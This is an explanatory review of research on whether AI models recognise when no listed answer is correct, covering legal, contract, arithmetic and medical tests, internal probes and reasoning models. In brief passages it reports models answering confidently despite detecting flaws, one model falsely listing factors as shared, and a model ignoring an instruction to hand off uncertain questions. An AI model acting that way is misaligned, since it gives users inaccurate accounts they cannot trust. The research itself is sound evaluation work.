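Users of a decision model can change how readily it abstains by moving the threshold on its probability of "none". For example, in its own choices, pplx-decider recognized 43.5% of the items with no true holding, with a false-abstention rate of 1.8%. Lowering the threshold raised these rates to 57.7% and 4.2%. That change seems worthwhile for legal research, since it would catch about 237 more missing holdings while adding about 87 needless abstentions.

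The AUROC of the "none" probability, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was 0.89 for pplx-decider, 0.86 for d1-ultra, 0.78 for Jev and 0.73 for GPT-6 Luna Decisions. So pplx-decider's probability was the best of the four at separating questions that lacked the true holding from those that listed it. Its actual choices still had nearly twice Jev's wrong-pick rate, because Jev chose "none" more readily.

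Even with a threshold, no decision model beat Gemini. At a false-abstention rate of 4.2%, Gemini recognized 62.2% of the items with no true holding, and pplx-decider recognized 57.7%. But when Demir matched false-abstention rates in this way with the other five language models, pplx-decider and d1-ultra beat all five. Both decision models are also cheap enough to check another model's answers.

Asking a chatbot to state its confidence is a possible substitute. In a pilot with 1,000 items, GPT-6 Luna gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. It picked a holding in 60% of the items that had no correct one, and its average confidence in those wrong picks was 91. Rejecting every answer with confidence below 90 removed many of these wrong picks, but a user would need items with known answers to learn that the cutoff had to be so high.

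### How far the results apply

The test included none of the strongest models of late 2026. The most expensive model tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cost 66 cents per 1,000 questions, and most cost less than 10 cents. The language models ran at the lowest reasoning setting above none (GPT-4o mini has no such setting) and could reply only with the label of an option. In Kim and Jung's mathematics test, GPT-5 had a much lower wrong-pick rate than the older and smaller GPT-4.1 models, so a stronger model with time to reason might do much better here too.

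Demir's only prompt asked which holding "is the one the citing court gave", which suggests that one of them is. Only the sixth option indicated that none might be, and in other experiments an explicit instruction to abstain when nothing fits has made a large difference.

The experiment also covers only poorly matched holdings. In practice, a case may be from the wrong jurisdiction, a later court may have overruled it, or it may not exist. A model could be good at noticing a poorly matched holding and still miss all of these problems.

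### Cases in which the court found no violation

Munot's *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* reports worse results on a legal test. Three decision models read the facts of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and had to select the articles of the European Convention on Human Rights that had been violated. Each list had ten articles plus "none of the above". On 153 lists where "none" was correct, Jev chose it 37% of the time, GPT-6 Luna Decisions 17% and Liquid d1 7%.

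These figures don't show whether the models can tell when the right article is missing, because Munot did not remove anything from the lists. The court found at least one violation in 847 of the dataset's 1,000 test cases, and this test uses the other 153, in which it found none. "None of the above" is correct for those cases because the government won.

To choose "none", a model has to predict the court's verdict from the facts, which is a different and arguably harder task than noticing that a list lacks the right authority. Lawyers often disagree about whether the facts of a case amount to a violation. In this dataset, always guessing that the court found a violation would be right about 85% of the time, and a model that has learned roughly this rate will rarely choose "none".

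Munot offered the "none" option only in the 153 cases where it was correct, so we can't calculate how often the models would choose it wrongly. We can't tell whether Jev scored 37% and Liquid d1 7% because Jev has better judgement or because it is more willing to answer "none", as in CaseHOLD.

When exactly one article had been violated, the models' confidence was well calibrated, with an average error of 1 to 3 percentage points. When no article had been violated and there was no "none" option, their average confidence in the article they chose was still between 0.83 and 0.87. Good calibration when a correct answer is listed is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence will be reliable when none is.

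### Contracts that do not mention the point

A similar problem arises in contract review without any editing. In ContractNLI, a 2021 dataset by Koreeda and Manning, a model reads a non-disclosure agreement and 17 fixed statements, such as one saying that the party receiving confidential information may sometimes copy it. For each statement, the model decides whether the contract supports it, contradicts it or doesn't mention it.

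"Not mentioned" means that the document doesn't settle the question. Unlike the abstention option in most tests, it is an ordinary answer rather than a trick, and it is correct for 903 of the 2,091 judgements in the test set (43%).

In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran Jev and nine language models on this test set. Overall accuracy ranged from 74.2% for the small Qwen 3.5 4B to 83.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Jev scored 77.4%. GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model, scored 81.8%, so greater capability doesn't seem to help much here.

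Overall accuracy doesn't show how the models handled missing terms. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also broke down the results for four of the models on 93 statements, each from a different contract. They asked about each statement twelve times, changing the request slightly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the number of statements in brackets.

| Model | Supported (38) | Contradicted (13) | Not mentioned (42) |
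|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 86.8 | 92.3 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89.7 | 77.6 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 84.2 | 84.6 | 74.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.8 | 66.0 | 84.9 |

Three of the four models were least accurate on "not mentioned" statements, while Claude Sonnet 5 did worst on contradictions. With only 42 statements, each rate in the last column could easily be off by 10 to 15 points, but the gap between Jev and Claude Sonnet 5 is probably real.

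Jev's last place in that column is surprising because it was the model most willing to choose "none" on CaseHOLD, though the two studies used slightly different versions of Jev. A model's tendency to abstain apparently isn't stable. It may depend on how the option to abstain is worded or on what the other options look like.

Jev also gave the same wrong answer all twelve times for 17 of the 93 statements. The right answer to 13 of those was "not mentioned". Asking several times and taking a majority vote would not have corrected any of the 17.

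Some of these errors are debatable. In one agreement, the receiving party promises not to use the information except as the agreement sets out. Jev had to judge the statement that the agreement grants no right to the information. The official answer is "not mentioned", because a limit on use is not a statement about rights. Jev answered "contradicted" every time. A lawyer could defend that answer, since permission to use information in certain ways looks like a kind of right. Six of the 93 statements were of this type, and Jev answered four of them wrongly on all twelve attempts. Its low score may therefore partly reflect a different interpretation of what a contract implies.

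### Told to stop when there is no argument to make

Lawyers write arguments as well as choose among answers, and sometimes there is no argument to make. Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, tested language models on this with made-up trade secret cases. They described each case as a list of factors, which are standard facts that each favor one side. A model received a current case and two precedents and had to write three short arguments: one for the plaintiff, a reply for the defendant and a rebuttal. Each side was supposed to cite the precedent that helped it and point to the factors that precedent shared with the current case.

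In 30 sets of cases, the current case shared no factors with either precedent. In a simplified example, the owner of a secret had taken security measures and the defendant had used invasive techniques to get it. In one precedent, the owner had disclosed the information in negotiations and in public. In the other, people could have reverse engineered it or found it elsewhere. The prompt told the model to output a set phrase and stop if it found no common factors. The eight models stopped this often:

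- GPT-4o: 26 of 30
- Qwen QwQ 32B: 17
- Llama 4 Maverick: 15
- DeepSeek-R1 (a 70-billion-parameter version): 7
- Llama 3 70B: 1
- GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Llama 4 Scout: 0

This result is a stronger sign of a problem than the CaseHOLD results in one respect, because the task needs no legal knowledge. A model only has to compare short lists, and the prompt includes exact instructions for when they don't overlap. The failures took different forms. In one, GPT-4o correctly listed facts of the current case that favored the plaintiff but ignored the requirement that a precedent share them. In another, DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning that it should stop if there were no common factors, then named two factors and falsely listed them as shared by the current case and the precedent.

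Zhang, Gray and colleagues do not report how often the models stopped when an argument was possible. GPT-4o can't have done so very often, because it mentioned 85% of the available factors in those cases. Its 26 out of 30 is therefore fairly good evidence that it could distinguish cases where an argument was possible from cases where none was. But the sample is small, the cases are synthetic, and the models date from May 2025 or earlier. The task might be trivial for the leading models of late 2026.

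### When a search misses the source

Many legal tools search a library of documents and then answer from what they find. If the search misses the key passage, the tool should report that it can't answer from the results. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) recreated this situation with 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. For each question, they removed the supporting passage and gave the model ten others, some chosen because they looked relevant.

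They also kept every passage on the same topic out of those ten. For instance, if the answer was in section 5.7.3 of the source book, no other part of section 5.7 could appear. This safeguard, which the medical deletion tests mostly lacked, makes a neighboring passage much less likely to reveal the answer. A model might still know the answer from training, but it was instructed to use only the passages.

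Franzone and colleagues don't report how often the four models that wrote answers abstained. They used those answers to test other models as judges. When the key passage was missing, the judges had to prefer an abstention to an unsupported answer. Before any extra training, Ministral, an eight-billion-parameter model, picked the better of two answers 59.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is only indirect evidence about abstention, because the figure also includes pairs that tested accuracy or completeness. Language models labeled the answers, and no lawyer checked the labels.

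### Questions from people without a lawyer

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four early chatbots (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2) about US federal cases, including whether a given case was real. None of the four ever abstained on that question, at any level of the federal courts. Many did abstain when asked to quote from an opinion, so they were capable of declining.

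People who represent themselves in court may be the most exposed to such errors. They often leave out facts that a lawyer would know to include, and they may describe their problem using popular misconceptions about the law. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that the most worrying outcome, in which the model accepts the user's mistaken premise and builds its answer on it, is probably also the most common. This is plausible, given how many models answered questions about an imaginary organ, but the paper assumes it and doesn't measure it.

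The tests by Demir, Munot and both Zhang teams wouldn't detect this problem, because they give the model a well-formed question along with a court opinion, a statement of facts, a contract or a list of factors. A more direct test could take a real legal question, remove a fact that decides it or add a common misconception, and check whether the model asks for the missing fact or corrects the misconception.

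## Do these failures show that models do not know when no answer is right?

When a model picks a wrong diagnosis from a list that lacks the right one, it may have no internal signal that distinguishes this list from an ordinary one, or it may have such a signal and pick an option anyway. The exam score is the same in both cases. A better prompt or a lower threshold for rejecting all the options might fix the second problem, but neither can fix the first, because there is no signal to use.

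Researchers who write that a model "knows" no answer is right usually mean only that it has such a signal, and "knows" means the same here.

### Three explanations and what they predict

- Recall: the model has learned which answers go with which questions and has nothing to go on once the usual answer is gone. It should then do badly on brand-new questions even when the right answer is listed.
- Compliance: the model detects that every option is wrong but follows the instruction to pick one. Permission to choose "none" should then fix most of the failures without adding any knowledge.
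- No signal: nothing in the model distinguishes a list with a right answer from a list without one. Its probability for "none" should then be about the same on both, and asking about each option separately shouldn't help.

Knowing that no option is right, expressing it and acting on it are separate steps. A model knows that no option is right if its internal computation reliably differs between lists with and without a correct answer. It expresses this if the difference shows in its output, such as in a higher probability for "none" or a remark in its reasoning. It acts on this if it chooses "none". If compliance explains the failures, the model knows that no option is right but does not act on it, whereas under the other two explanations it does not know.

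### Sums with no right answer

The clearest test of these explanations uses simple arithmetic. In *When the Right Answer Is Missing*, Zhong, Li and Lai (2026) tested the decision model Jev on 100 randomly generated problems, such as 674 + 27 − 60, which equals 641. One version of each problem listed the right answer and two wrong numbers close to it. The other listed three wrong numbers (642, 639 and 644 in this example). Both versions included a "None" option and explained when to use it.

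Jev chose the right number 99% of the time when it was listed, but chose "None" only 7% of the time when it wasn't. In the example, Jev picked 639.

Zhong and colleagues then asked Jev a yes-or-no question about each number separately. On the lists without a right answer, it rejected all three numbers 99% of the time. In a similar experiment with 50 problems, Jev judged all three numbers correctly 90% of the time when one was right and 92% when none was, so it wasn't just saying no to everything.

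None of the three explanations fits these failures well. Jev can't have memorized random sums, and it clearly has a signal that the listed numbers are wrong. It was also explicitly allowed to choose "None", so an instruction to pick something can't be the whole problem. When the problem stated the result in advance, Jev chose "None" correctly every time, and it made no mistakes on questions about refund policies and eligibility rules. It failed mostly when it had to add or subtract and search the list in a single step.

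So Jev had the knowledge but didn't use it properly when choosing from a list. The answer format mattered a great deal even when each number was asked about separately. When Zhong and colleagues posed otherwise identical questions as a choice between "true" and "false", instead of using Jev's built-in yes-or-no format, Jev correctly rejected all three numbers only 27% of the time.

Jev's probabilities for the original lists did contain some of the signal. Jev tended to give "None" a higher probability when no number was right, though seldom the highest on the list. Zhong and colleagues used separate problems to set a threshold above which "None" would be taken as the answer, even if another option had a higher probability. This raised correct rejections from 7% to 79%, while accuracy on lists with a right answer fell only from 99% to 97%.

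A gap between knowing and acting is probably easiest to find in arithmetic, because a sum is either right or wrong. But a hint of the same gap appeared in 2022 in the models that Kadavath and colleagues tested. The models became much less accurate and less well calibrated when "none of the above" replaced an option, but they were well calibrated when asked whether a single proposed answer was true.

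### How a bad option can get a high probability

Suppose a model assesses four diagnoses separately and gives the first a 5% chance of being right and the other three 1% each. At most one can be right, so these figures imply a 92% chance that none of them is. Dividing each figure by their total, 8%, forces them to sum to 100%. The first diagnosis then has a 62.5% chance and the others 12.5% each.

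A second list might start with chances of 0.60, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.12. These total 0.96, and dividing each by the total gives the first diagnosis 62.5% again. The final probabilities are the same for both lists, although the chance that the right diagnosis is listed is 8% for the first and 96% for the second.

Decision models have this step built in. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, describes the usual formula, in which each option *j* gets a raw score *z* and then a probability

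*p*ⱼ = exp(*z*ⱼ) / Σ exp(*z*ₗ),

where the sum runs over all the listed options. (The full version also divides each score by a constant called the temperature.) Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the result, so the formula keeps only the differences between options. An ordinary language model can put some of its probability on other text, such as an objection. But a researcher who reads only the probabilities of the option labels, and rescales them to sum to one, throws that part away.

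A "none" option can restore the lost information. In the first example, "none" would get 0.92 and the first diagnosis would return to 0.05. But this works only if the model gives "none" a high score because the other options are poor, and Jev mostly failed to do this with sums.

### Choosing the least incorrect option

Wang and colleagues propose that models often pick the option they find least incorrect, without judging it to be right. To test this, they kept only questions that a model answered correctly in every order of the options. They then asked the model about each option separately, and in another test replaced the right option with "none of the above". These are the results on MMLU questions, in percent, without worked examples in the prompt.

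| Model | Accepts the right option | Rejects a wrong option | Chooses "none" when it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.1 | 73.0 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.6 | 65.9 | 43.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.6 | 68.5 | 23.7 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 90.7 | 58.8 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 97.2 | 41.7 | 22.6 |

These older models often accepted wrong answers even when they were shown one answer at a time. Llama 3 70B did so more than half the time, on questions it had reliably answered correctly. Jev had a different problem, since its judgements of individual answers were nearly perfect.

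The second column also limits how much asking about each option separately could have helped. A model can't reject every wrong option on a larger share of questions than its average rejection rate. GPT-4o could therefore have rejected the whole list on at most 73% of the questions, compared with the 60.3% where it chose "none". It would still have failed on at least 27% of the questions, down from about 40%. A stricter cutoff for saying yes might have lowered that figure, since models in the table seem to say yes too readily. For GPT-3.5, the list itself may have caused more of the failures.

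Wang and colleagues also report that models' confidence in wrong options was between 84% and 99% of their confidence in right ones. They averaged only over wrong options that the model had already accepted, so the result shows that models are about as confident when they wrongly accept an option as when they rightly accept one. It doesn't show that models find most wrong options nearly as plausible as the right one.

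### Judging medical options one at a time

Du and colleagues tried judging each option separately on 8,742 medical questions, all of which still listed the right answer. For the appendicitis case, they would ask "Is appendicitis the correct diagnosis?" and then ask the same about the other three options. If the probabilities of yes were 0.84, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02, they would divide each by the total, 0.90, which gives appendicitis 0.93.

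Asking separate questions instead of a single joint question hardly changed Jev's overall accuracy, but it made Jev's probabilities a better guide to which answers to trust. Among the 5% of answers with the highest probabilities, accuracy was above 99% with separate questions and about 94% to 95% with the joint question. Among the top 25%, the advantage of separate questions was less than one percentage point for one version of Jev and about 2.4 points for the other. Jev 1.13 never gave an answer a probability of exactly one with separate questions, but it did so for 1,819 answers with the joint question, and 102 of those were wrong.

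The same method hurt other models. For D3-27B, accuracy among the top 20% of answers fell from 97.9% to 91.5%, and all four versions of StartLux also got worse. Perhaps training taught these models to assign better probabilities to whole lists than to single claims, but Du and colleagues don't test this. Asking separate questions therefore doesn't work for every model, even for choosing which answers to trust.

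In this form, they also can't reveal a missing answer, because the method still forces the results to sum to one. If a patient's four diagnoses scored 0.05, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the first would again come out at 62.5%. It would be better to keep the raw scores and reject the list when all are low. Zhong and colleagues did essentially this with arithmetic problems, but no one seems to have tried it on medical questions with the right diagnosis removed.

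### Predicting one's own success

Another way to find out whether a model knows something is to look for a signal that doesn't normally appear in its answers. Kadavath and colleagues made an early attempt with a measure called P(IK), short for "the probability that I know". They had a model answer each question many times and recorded how often it was right. They then trained a small extra output to predict this rate from the question alone.

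The predictions worked well on questions like those in training. After training on trivia alone, the extra output could also partly separate the math and coding questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, although its probabilities were poorly calibrated on these questions. P(IK) also rose, as it should, when the prompt included a useful hint or a relevant document.

This evidence is about whether models recognize that they don't know an answer, which is different from recognizing that no listed answer is right. A model may be sure that the patient has appendicitis, and so have a high P(IK), even though appendicitis isn't on the list. In fact, a model should find it easiest to notice that the right answer is missing when it is sure what that answer is.

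It is also unclear how much of the signal is self-knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that the output might learn how hard a question is in general. They compared two similarly capable models trained on different data and found that each predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues, 2026) found no such advantage on standard evaluations, where classifiers that read a model's own internal states did about as well as classifiers that read another model's. This dispute matters less for missing answers, because whether a list contains the right answer is a fact about the list, so a signal can be useful without being self-knowledge.

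### Reading a signal from inside a reasoning model

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined five reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters for a signal that a problem was unanswerable. One of their math problems asks for (1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3 minus 1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3) without defining ⊗. The prompt told models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. The best of the five, Qwen3-14B, did so on 54% of the unanswerable problems, and the worst on 17%.

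To see whether the models had detected more than they reported, Liu and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity:

1. They collected 2,000 pairs of problems, each with an answerable and an unanswerable version, and ran the model on them.
2. At random points in the model's reasoning, they recorded the numbers that one of its layers was producing. Call this list of numbers *x*.
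3. They looked for weights *θ* such that σ(*θ* · *x*) is close to 1 for unanswerable problems and close to 0 for answerable ones. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
4. On a new problem, they averaged these values over the reasoning so far and classified the problem as unanswerable if the average was above 0.5.

The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and by the end most were right more than 80% of the time. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models recognize the flaw internally but answer anyway.

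That goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Researchers trained the probe using labels they supplied, so it shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have learned to detect something other than unanswerability, such as odd wording. The altered problems had missing facts, unrealistic conditions or no question, and such edits can make the text read strangely.

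A more specific problem is that the probe reads the model's activity while the model is writing, so it could be picking up doubts the model has already written down. In one failed attempt at the ⊗ problem, the model wrote that the problem might lack sufficient information and then carried on. Picking up such remarks would also explain why the probe's accuracy rises as the reasoning gets longer. In that case, the model has already stated the flaw in plain text but failed to act on it.

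The reported accuracy also covers all the problems together, including those on which the model correctly abstained. The probe may do worse on the failures, which are the cases that matter here. One reason to suspect this is that when Liu and colleagues interrupted the models and asked for an answer, the models gave "I don't know" with less confidence in the failed cases than in the successful ones.

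In more than half of the cases where a model reasoned in circles until it ran out of space, interrupting it produced a correct "I don't know" at least once. Models could also often explain the flaw when asked why a question was unanswerable, but that request had already told them it was unanswerable.

### Changing the signal to see what happens

A stronger test is to alter the signal and check whether behavior changes with it. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) did this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using Gemma 3 27B and four-option trivia questions. They added a fifth option that let the model abstain, and warned it in the prompt that some questions might have no correct answer.

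They averaged the model's internal activity over 25 questions on which it was confident and over 25 on which it wasn't, then subtracted the second average from the first. Adding a small multiple of this difference to the model's activity on new questions made it more confident, and it abstained less often. Subtracting it had the opposite effects.

One weakness is that Kumaran and colleagues picked the 50 questions by comparing the model's confidence in its best answer with its confidence in abstaining. The difference they added therefore partly encoded a tendency to abstain, so some effect on abstention was to be expected. Still, in a further analysis, they attributed most of the effect to a shift in confidence rather than a change in how the model turns confidence into a choice. In their account, the model first forms a confidence and then compares it with a threshold, so it can go wrong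 at either stage.

Every question in the experiment had a correct option, despite the warning. The experiment therefore shows that a model's uncertainty about its own answer can make it abstain, but not that the model can detect a missing answer.

Asking a model how sure it is may be a poor way to find out what it has detected. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) argues that the confidence a model states reflects how committed it is to its answer more than how likely the answer is to be right. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) ignores self-reports and instead tests whether models use their own confidence strategically. It finds increasingly strong evidence of this in leading models released since early 2024.

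### High confidence with nothing to go on

Most of the evidence so far suggests that models know more than they act on. *Beyond Answer Confidence*, an October 2026 audit of Jev by Shankaranarayana, Runje and Jannink, suggests otherwise. According to Demir, the audit shows that Jev's confidence can stay high even when it receives no information relevant to the answer. Brom cites the audit to argue more broadly that good calibration on familiar tasks doesn't reveal when knowledge is missing.

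Jev is well calibrated on familiar tasks. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports a median calibration error of 0.028 per dataset, although Jev was slightly overconfident on 20 of 22 datasets. This is compatible with its failures on questions that have no right answer, because calibration error is an average over all questions. Suppose 1% of the questions in a test lack the necessary facts, and a model answers them with 90% confidence but is right 25% of the time. Those questions would add less than 0.01 to its calibration error.

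The audit's result is what we would expect if Jev had no signal that information was missing. But forced normalization might explain part of it, because a slight preference for one option can turn into a high probability when the numbers have to sum to one. Separate yes-or-no judgements, without normalization, would help distinguish between these explanations.

*What Can't Jev Decide?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that Jev's confidence was lower on some errors but not others. In one test, Jev read a log of people joining and leaving projects and had to say which projects one person belonged to at the end. Its confidence tended to be lower when it combined the entries incorrectly, with an AUROC of 0.83 for separating right answers from wrong ones. Yang and colleagues then added a one-line summary that left out the person's last move. Jev usually followed the outdated summary even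 though the log contradicted it, and the AUROC fell to 0.53, close to guessing. When the log had only two moves by that person, the AUROC was 0.26, meaning that Jev tended to be more confident when it followed the outdated summary than when it answered correctly.

The same study has a clear example of a model expressing uncertainty without acting on it. On 738 realistic decision tasks, Jev's confidence separated its right and wrong answers very well (an AUROC of 0.94). Yang and colleagues also let Jev hand questions to a stronger model and instructed it to do so when unsure, but it did this for only 3 of its 40 errors.

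### Does Jev suppress an "I don't know"?

Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, argues that Jev has a hidden third answer besides true and false. He gave Jev problems where the exact probability of an event was known, and asked in different formats whether the event was true. Jev's yes-or-no probabilities were off by 0.08 on average. When it had to choose between "True" and "False", they were off by 0.24, mostly because it gave "True" too much probability.

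Porcedda explains this with the same arithmetic as before. Suppose Jev internally assigns 0.400 to true, 0.233 to false and 0.367 to uncertain. If the uncertain part is dropped and the other two have to sum to one, "True" gets 0.400 / 0.633, or 0.632, so a statement that Jev gave less than an even chance of being true now looks probably true.

Adding the third value raised the median agreement with the true probabilities from 0.771 to 0.978, where 1 is perfect. But the second score is more lenient, because any interval that contains the true probability gets full marks, and the intervals were 0.29 wide on average. When Porcedda instead used his formula to correct the single probability, the median rose to 0.903, which is a fairer measure of the improvement.

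The correction may be useful, but it is weak evidence of a hidden "I don't know". Porcedda didn't measure the uncertain part directly. He calculated it from *μ*, Jev's average rating on a ten-level scale from completely false to completely true, as

*U* = *μ*^0.53 (1 − *μ*)^1.01.

This formula gives about 0.34 when *μ* is 0.2 and about 0.17 when *μ* is 0.8. Jev would then be twice as uncertain about a statement with a 20% chance of being true as about its negation, which makes little sense for a measure of ignorance. A simple bias toward answering "True" would explain the data at least as well. *U* also depends only on *μ*, so it can't distinguish a coin known to be fair from a question with no evidence. Porcedda notes that his model need not match how Jev encodes truth.

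### What a wrong pick on an exam shows

Exam results in medicine and law mostly measure what models do rather than what they know. A wrong-pick rate counts how often a model picks a wrong answer with one prompt and one answer format, at whatever threshold it happens to use for picking an answer.

These results are stronger evidence when models succeed than when they fail. A model that often chooses "none" when no option is right, and rarely does so otherwise, must have some signal that distinguishes the two kinds of question. If a model rarely chooses "none" at all, that doesn't show whether it has such a signal.

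Some models with poor scores clearly have some ability to recognize when no answer is right. On MetaMedQA, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho report that Jev chose "I don't know or cannot answer" only 18 times, but 17 of those choices were right, compared with about two expected by chance. GPT-4o's much higher recall after a warning may also be evidence of this ability. And GPT-5 mini wrote that its answer to Kim and Jung's graph problem wasn't listed, then chose a different answer.

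In law, the probability a model gives "none" is an imperfect signal that the true holding is missing. Given one item that lacks the true holding and one that lists it, the best of Demir's four decision models gives "none" the higher probability on the item that lists it about 11% of the time, and the weakest does so about 27% of the time. Moving the threshold can't correct these ranking errors.

The signal seems weakest for questions that can't be answered at all. GPT-6 Sol was highly confident in most of its wrong answers to MetaMedQA's unanswerable questions, so if it detected a problem with them, its probabilities didn't reflect that.

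## Does step-by-step reasoning help?

Two results from 2025 seem to conflict. When Bedi and colleagues removed the right answer from 68 medical licensing questions, the two reasoning models they tested lost the least accuracy. But Kirichenko and colleagues reported that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average.

### How AbstentionBench works

AbstentionBench has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones, from 20 datasets. Sixteen are existing datasets on general topics, and four cover mathematics and science. The unanswerable questions are of six kinds:

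- No one knows the answer, as with which country will host the 2050 Olympics.
- The premise is false, as in a question about when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training, as with the current audience score of a television series.
- The answer depends on viewpoint, as with who is the most innovative living inventor.
- The accompanying text lacks a needed fact. One text mentions only that a counselor advised Betty and James, and the question is which of them wants to study science.
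- The user's meaning is unclear, as in a question about when "we" last missed a basketball tournament.

For three of the mathematics and science datasets, Kirichenko and colleagues took ordinary exam questions and deleted everything before the final question. One of the resulting questions is, in full, "How many bolts in total does it take?" For the medical questions in MediQ, they deleted all the information about the patient.

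Models replied in free text, and a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply was an abstention. The human labels used to check this judge cover only replies from two non-reasoning models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, so it is less clear how well it judges replies from reasoning models.

The 20 models included GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and many open models. Their abstention ranged from almost perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost none on MediQ. Listing options may make models less likely to abstain. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 91% of the damaged school mathematics problems, which had no options, but on only 70% of the damaged multiple-choice mathematics questions and 53% of the multiple-choice science ones. These sets also differ in difficulty, so the comparison is only suggestive.

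### Reasoning models and the models they came from

The 24% figure comes from two comparisons, each between an ordinary model and a version that other developers had trained further to reason. The two versions therefore differ mainly in that training. The figures are percentages averaged over the datasets.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstains on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
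| Llama 3.3 70B | 78 | 66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B (reasoning) | 81 | 46 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75 | 71 |
| s1.1 32B (reasoning) | 80 | 43 |

The drops are 20 and 28 percentage points, so "24%" means 24 points. As a share of the original rates, the loss is about 35%.

One example is a problem about how fast the top of a sliding ladder is moving when it is 3 meters above the ground, with four speeds as answer choices. Early in its reasoning, s1.1 wrote that the problem "didn't state the length of the ladder". It tried several lengths, noted that the speed of the bottom was also missing, and suggested working backwards from the answer choices. Its final answer was 6√2 meters per second.

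The test procedure may have made this worse by pushing models to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues stopped the reasoning after about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and started s1.1's reply with the words "Final Answer:". In all four s1.1 failures that they print, the reasoning breaks off mid-sentence or mid-equation. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because R1 Distill often finished well before the limit on two of the mathematics datasets and still abstained less than the original Llama.

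Raising s1.1's reasoning budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed level on one mathematics dataset and fell on another. For o1, the effect was inconsistent. On the science questions, o1 abstained 63% of the time at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high. On the two mathematics sets, effort made almost no difference.

Kirichenko and colleagues also used a system prompt, which precedes the user's question, to tell models to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient, question false assumptions, and choose a listed option only if the question gave enough information. Both ordinary and reasoning models then abstained more often, without many more needless abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can fix the underlying weakness, but the improvement suggests that part of the problem is how models interpret their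 task.

### Why both results could be right

The two studies gave models different tasks. The questions that Bedi and colleagues altered still had an answer, which a model could work out and look for on the list. Questions in AbstentionBench usually have no answer, so more reasoning gives the model more chances to invent the missing fact, as s1.1 did with the ladder.

If this is right, reasoning should help models notice that a right answer is missing, but help less or even hurt when the correct conclusion is that nothing follows. One model seems to show both effects. R1 Distill Llama 70B lost 20 points in AbstentionBench. But what appears to be the same model kept more of its accuracy than most others when Sánchez Salido and colleagues replaced right answers with "none of the other answers".

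Results from Jev, a decision model that can't write out any reasoning, also fit the first half of the explanation. On sums with no right option, Jev reliably chose "None" only when the problem stated the result.

### Switching reasoning on and off

Kim and Jung tested this more directly with their mathematics questions. They removed the correct option and asked models either to give only an answer or to write out their reasoning first. All figures are percentages.

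| Model | Original accuracy, answer only | Original accuracy, with reasoning | Abstains when right option is missing, answer only | Abstains when right option is missing, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.4 | 96.5 | 18.4 | 83.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 47.7 | 95.3 | 41.6 | 69.0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 28.0 | 78.1 | 36.4 | 47.8 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 93.9 | 96.2 | 85.5 | 90.1 |
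| GPT-5 mini | 97.3 | 97.5 | 84.5 | 85.6 |

Abstention rose by more than 10 points only in the three models whose accuracy also rose sharply, as we would expect if models detect a missing answer by calculating the correct one. GPT-5 mini reasons privately before replying under either prompt, which probably explains why its results barely changed.

Without written reasoning, GPT-4.1 mini abstained on 41.6% of all the altered questions and on the same share of those it had reliably answered in their original form. Being able to pick the right option apparently didn't help it notice when that option was gone. With written reasoning, it abstained on 72.4% of the altered questions it had reliably answered in their original form.

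The results for questions with no answer are less favorable to reasoning. On MetaMedQA, reasoning slightly improved GPT-6 Sol's recognition of missing answers but made it more likely to pick a substantive answer about the imaginary organ. (MedAbstain's step-by-step results are too unreliable to help here.)

*DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark from October, compared 13 models with their "thinking" mode on and off. When the models could rely only on their own knowledge, thinking lowered correct abstention by an average of 14 percentage points. But some of this loss may be harmless. Across 3,404 matched pairs of replies, thinking changed 372 abstentions into "premise denials", in which the model rejects an assumption in the question, and only 51 premise denials into abstentions. That shift averaged 8.6 points per model, more than half the size of the overall drop. Rejecting a false premise is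 at least as useful as saying "I don't know", though rejecting a true premise that the model doesn't recognize would be a new mistake.

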